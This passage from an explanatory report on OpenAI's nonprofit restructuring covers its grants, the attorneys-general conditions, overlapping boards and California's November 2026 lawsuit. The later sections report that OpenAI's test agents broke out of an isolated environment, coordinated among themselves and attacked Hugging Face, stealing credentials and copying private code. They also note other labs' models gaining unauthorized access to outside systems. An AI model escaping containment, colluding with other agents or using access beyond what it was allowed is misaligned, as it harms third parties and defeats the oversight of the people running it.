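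Obsolete predicted in May 2025 that the nonprofit would spend much of its money providing OpenAI's services to charities and governments that could make trouble for the company. The fund has not worked that way. OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) told applicants that their choice of AI tools would not affect the nonprofit's decisions. But the nonprofit does favour groups that want to try AI, and OpenAI sells one of the best-known AI products.

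### How the grants compare with the stake

Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker, called the first round "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources. The December 2025 grants equaled about 0.03 percent of the nonprofit's stake, then worth $130 billion. Private foundations in the United States must generally pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. On $130 billion, that would be $6.5 billion, or 160 times the December grants.

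The payout rule does not apply to the nonprofit, which calls itself a foundation but is legally a public charity. It also could not simply pay out $6.5 billion in cash, because nearly all its wealth is in shares of a company that is not publicly traded. It began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, and the first round of grants was almost three times that. To pay out 5 percent a year from its shares, it would have to sell about 1.3 percent of the company annually.

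The early grants are a poor measure of what the charity was owed. Although they were large compared with the $7.5 million OpenAI gave away in 2024, they were tiny compared with the nonprofit's new stake. A foundation with a hundredth of the nonprofit's assets could have paid for the whole first round.

On 1 December 2026, The New York Times reported newer figures from a tax filing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces much of the story. At the end of 2025, the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, making it the largest US charity by estimated assets. Its 2025 grants totaled about $41 million. A Chinese report on the filing, 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), adds that the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out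 several hundred million dollars.

| Grants or benchmark | Amount | Value of assets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, December 2025 | $40.5 million | $130 billion | 0.03% |
| All grants in 2025 | about $41 million | $167 billion | 0.02% |
| Grants approved in eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | $167 billion | 0.6% |
| 5 percent payout, October 2025 value | $6.5 billion | $130 billion | 5% |
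| 5 percent payout, end-2025 value | $8.35 billion | $167 billion | 5% |

The 2026 approvals are about 25 times the 2025 total, so the nonprofit's first $40.5 million is an outdated measure of its grantmaking. They match its promise, made earlier in the year, to invest at least $1 billion over twelve months. In October 2025 it made a larger pledge of $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for limiting AI's risks. OpenAI gave no timetable for that pledge. At the 2026 pace, $25 billion would take nearly 17 years, though the pace may well keep rising.

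Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity and belongs to the coalition, does not think larger grants would settle the matter, because she objects to who makes the decisions. In January 2026 she said OpenAI's nonprofit was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion.

### Grants and subpoenas for the critics

PICO California, a network of faith and community organizers that took part in the commission's consultation, planned to stay in the coalition even though the nonprofit had chosen it for a $450,000 grant, more than twice the average. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the application was fairly light and that the grant restricted PICO's advocacy no more than the usual rules for charities do. He also said that PICO would urge the nonprofit to expand its grantmaking. The grant did not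 silence PICO, but it gave the group a reason to talk about grants. PICO's response doesn't show how the other 207 recipients behaved, and groups that decided to keep quiet would have no reason to announce it.

During the restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven advocacy groups that opposed it, TIME reported. One was the San Francisco Foundation, which had spoken at one of the commission's listening sessions. The subpoenas were part of the litigation with Musk and demanded internal communications about the groups' organizing and funding.

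OpenAI said it was looking for ties to Musk. It had some reason to, since Musk was a competitor asking a court to undo its plans, and OpenAI's lawyers had already told California that the coalition's legal arguments echoed those of the company's rivals. Bell said the subpoenas looked like "an attempt to intimidate folks". Whatever OpenAI intended, they could intimidate a small charity, which has to pay lawyers to answer them and may have to reveal who funds it. They also make it harder to believe that OpenAI's outreach to nonprofits in 2025 was only about listening.

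Ross, who no longer had a role at OpenAI, called the subpoenas "distressing" and worried about the signal they sent to other nonprofits. He attributed them to the AI industry's "hyper competitive culture" and said he had also seen an "epic struggle between mission and profit" inside the company. The commission had disbanded after delivering its report, and its members, including Ross, had no further say in how the nonprofit used its money.

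## What did the attorneys general require, and has it answered the critics?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, unlike the commission, could take OpenAI to court. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose the restructuring, on terms that let the nonprofit appoint the company's directors and kept the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit. Those terms met several of the critics' demands. But the nonprofit and the company still have almost the same directors, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over safety.

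### What each state could do

In December 2024, the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to OpenAI about the nonprofit's property, which he must protect even though the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She began reviewing OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2024. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she wanted the safety mission to come before the company's financial interests, the nonprofit to keep control, and the deal to give the nonprofit fair terms on money and access to technology. Her office hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the transaction.

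Either attorney general would probably have had to sue to stop the deal. But investors had tied billions of dollars to deadlines for the restructuring, so even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could have been very expensive. That gave both officials a strong bargaining position.

### OpenAI's answer to the critics

In April 2025, EyesOnOpenAI wanted Bonta to move the charitable assets to independent nonprofits, while Not For Private Gain wanted both attorneys general to preserve nonprofit control. In response to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI mentioned its new commission and said that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, a rival. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports the group's reply that none of the former OpenAI staff who had signed worked there.

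OpenAI again linked its critics to competitors in its 15 May letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Obsolete found Musk's name in the letter nearly twenty times. OpenAI was also emailing individual members of the coalition to propose "a different kind of partnership", built on trust and shared goals. Orson Aguilar forwarded the letter and the email to Obsolete and complained that OpenAI was "now implying that we are working with Musk". Not For Private Gain said it had taken no money from Musk or any other competitor.

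The lawyers had alleged only that the coalition's arguments echoed those of OpenAI's rivals, not that it worked with Musk. Still, members who read both documents had good reason to doubt the offer of partnership.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that the coalition was attacking a plan that did not exist. They said the nonprofit would keep control, so there was no conversion to halt and no reason to transfer its assets to anyone else. They rejected the comparison with California's health insurers for the same reason, and added that those cases rested on a law about health facilities. The lawyers described the May 2025 plan fairly, but the coalition had written before OpenAI announced it.

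Two other passages mattered more for the negotiations. The lawyers defined the charitable assets as principally the nonprofit's financial interests in the business. This definition left out control, which Not For Private Gain most wanted the state to protect. The lawyers also acknowledged that the directors the nonprofit chose would have to balance the mission against other interests, so the mission would not automatically come first.

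### The conditions of October 2025

California Attorney General Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October, and Delaware announced very similar terms the next day.

The nonprofit holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. This power does not depend on its 26 percent of the ordinary shares, so Fortune (2026) was wrong to report that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control". The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that can vote on directors.

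This control lasts only as long as the nonprofit holds the Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). If the nonprofit voted its 26 percent stake against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to be voted in favour for the removal to pass. Selling that stake to diversify, as the coalition wants, would weaken the nonprofit's ability to block removals.

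On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had not offered this in its May letter. Not For Private Gain had asked that month for the company's founding document to guarantee that the mission would come before profit, and the attorneys general secured that guarantee only for safety and security decisions. In other matters, such as lobbying, directors may still balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

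The attorneys general required OpenAI to keep its existing Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit. The committee can order safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers, so outsiders do not know exactly what the committee may veto.

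The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, the loss of its power over directors, or the move of either headquarters out of state. Bonta's office can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. The notice gives the office time to go to court, but the office cannot veto the change. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

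California Attorney General Bonta defended the outcome in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), saying the concessions his office secured ensured that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized". Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security".

### How the conditions compare with the commission's advice

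The commission had published its recommendations three months earlier.

| Subject | Commission, July 2025 | Attorneys general, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | Not covered | The nonprofit alone appoints them and can remove them |
| Safety decisions | Safety as "a structural mandate", with no rule for directors | Directors may consider only the mission |
| Halting a release | Not covered | The Safety and Security Committee can do it |
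| Nonprofit directors | Highest loyalty to the public mission | At least two who are not on the company's board |
| Conflicts of interest | Strict rules | Conflict policies, yearly training and independent committees |
| State oversight | Should continue after the restructuring | Advance notice and regular meetings |
| Public reports | Regular reports on progress toward the mission | At least one a year, from the company |
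| Resources for the nonprofit | Guaranteed funding | Free access to the company's staff and technology |
| Community feedback | Built into the nonprofit's governance | Not covered |

The commission had not asked for the three strongest protections, which are the power to appoint directors, the rule for safety decisions and the power to halt a release. OpenAI had offered the power to appoint directors two months before the commission reported, and Delaware credits that change of plan to "prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The commission and the attorneys general agreed most closely on public reports, conflicts of interest and continued state oversight. Even there, nothing shows that the commission influenced the result, and neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement mentions the commission.

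### Two boards with almost the same members

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the settlement "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. It objected that the nonprofit had lost its direct management of the business and its right to govern AGI once OpenAI built it. It also noted that the Charter's promise to assist a safer project was still not legally binding, because the company must publish the Charter but did not write the promise into its certificate of incorporation.

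The group worried most that every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors therefore mostly meant that these people could dismiss themselves. If they were loyal primarily to the company, the group wrote, the power would be "effectively meaningless". The attorneys general had required yearly training for people on both boards and, within a year, a second director who served only the nonprofit.

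In July 2026, OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain objected that both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined only the nonprofit's board. He founded the Alignment Research Center, one of the groups the commission had heard from.

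Christiano's appointment left nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors on both boards. This satisfies Delaware's condition that two directors not sit on the company's board. California requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only the nonprofit (NFP is the memorandum's abbreviation for the nonprofit). If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count. The critics have not pressed this reading. Not For Private Gain had asked for something closer to a new director with a background in safety than to an existing director who left the company's board.

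The coalition also objects to the directors' outside investments. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, lists a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that was in talks to sell power to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI.

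The card calls this "a pattern of self-dealing". The investments are clear conflicts of interest, but they do not show that OpenAI paid too much or that the directors voted on deals they had a stake in. OpenAI told Bonta in May 2025 that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and that most of its directors were independent. Under the memorandum, the company's own board decides who counts as independent. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the company had set up the three committees of independent directors that the attorneys general required.

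### The safety committee and the Hugging Face attack

There is some evidence that the Safety and Security Committee uses its powers. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more information had caused other delays and that it had met no resistance. OpenAI has not published details of these cases.

Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. These were taking cybersecurity tests in an environment that OpenAI meant to be isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack. They stole credentials and copied private code.

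Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's technical report and other sources, recounts that the company's staff had missed several warnings. In May a team noticed agents exchanging messages but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". An internal server crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

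The models were still being tested, so the committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models and could have demanded better isolation or monitoring, but only if someone had told it about the problem. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told it. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

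The committee is made up of part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants but had not appointed a chief executive. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore insist on staff for the committee, but nine of its directors also sit on the company's board.

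### The appeal to the securities regulator

By July 2026, OpenAI had begun preparing to sell shares to the public, and EyesOnOpenAI wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that protects investors. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explained the appeal the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. They wanted the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI had disclosed the risks in its governance. A nonprofit that must put its mission above the share price would control the company, and the company's certificate did not define the "safety and security" decisions on which the nonprofit had the final word. They added that Bonta's office, in reply to a public records request, had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI.

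The tactic is clever because a company that wants to list its shares has to answer the SEC. But the SEC's job is to make sure investors understand the risks. It has no duty to strengthen the nonprofit's control, and investors might even welcome a weaker nonprofit.

Aguilar and Bracy went too far in writing that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. Moelis had analyzed the deal for Delaware, and Bonta had agreed not to object partly because OpenAI represented the terms as financially fair to the nonprofit. But Delaware's announcement does not give Moelis's conclusions, so the public still cannot check whether the price was fair.

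### The report card

The report card refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta from the same source. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition sent him a letter that month, so the card is almost certainly its work. On nonprofit control, the card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". That is a fair description of a board with two separate directors out of eleven.

The coalition's claims about safety are less reliable. Citing the Fortune article, it writes that OpenAI removed safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. But the change was to the wording of a mission statement, and the memorandum left the legal purpose in the certificate of incorporation unchanged. Not For Private Gain, itself a critic of OpenAI, rated the company compliant on this point in September.

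The four safety teams that the coalition says OpenAI has dissolved since the restructuring cannot all have closed after it, because the restructuring was only a year old and the card later spreads the closures over "roughly two years". The coalition's only source for them is a careers blog. The claim that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the Safety and Security Committee properly is also too specific, because the memorandum mentions only resources for the nonprofit in general.

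The card's account of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI itself has documented, is better supported. But its statement that the agents escaped "undetected" is too simple. OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble and failed to act on them, which is arguably worse than not noticing them.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during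 testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

The state is suing under its public nuisance law and its unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint's caption cites no charity law, and its introduction does not mention the memorandum. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. He is not asking the court to replace directors or separate the boards. Any penalty against the nonprofit would come out of its charitable assets.

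OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes him saying that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. He has a point about other labs, since Anthropic's and Meta's models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

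In the memorandum, OpenAI promised Bonta quarterly meetings with senior executives and "timely information about its operations". If the complaint's accusation is right, those arrangements did not give him what he needed to know about the most serious safety failure since the restructuring. He reserved all his rights when he signed, so he can still bring a claim under the memorandum or charity law. Disputes over the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, where he filed the present lawsuit.
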